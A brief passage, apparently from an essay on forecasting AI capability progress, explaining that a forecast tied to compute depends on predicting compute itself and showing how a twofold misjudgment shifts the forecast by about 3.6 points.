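Forecasts would still require predicting the driver. Astronomers can calculate summer sunlight thousands of years ahead, but nobody can predict compute that way. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, misjudging future compute by a factor of two would shift the forecast by 3.6 points, or about three months of progress.
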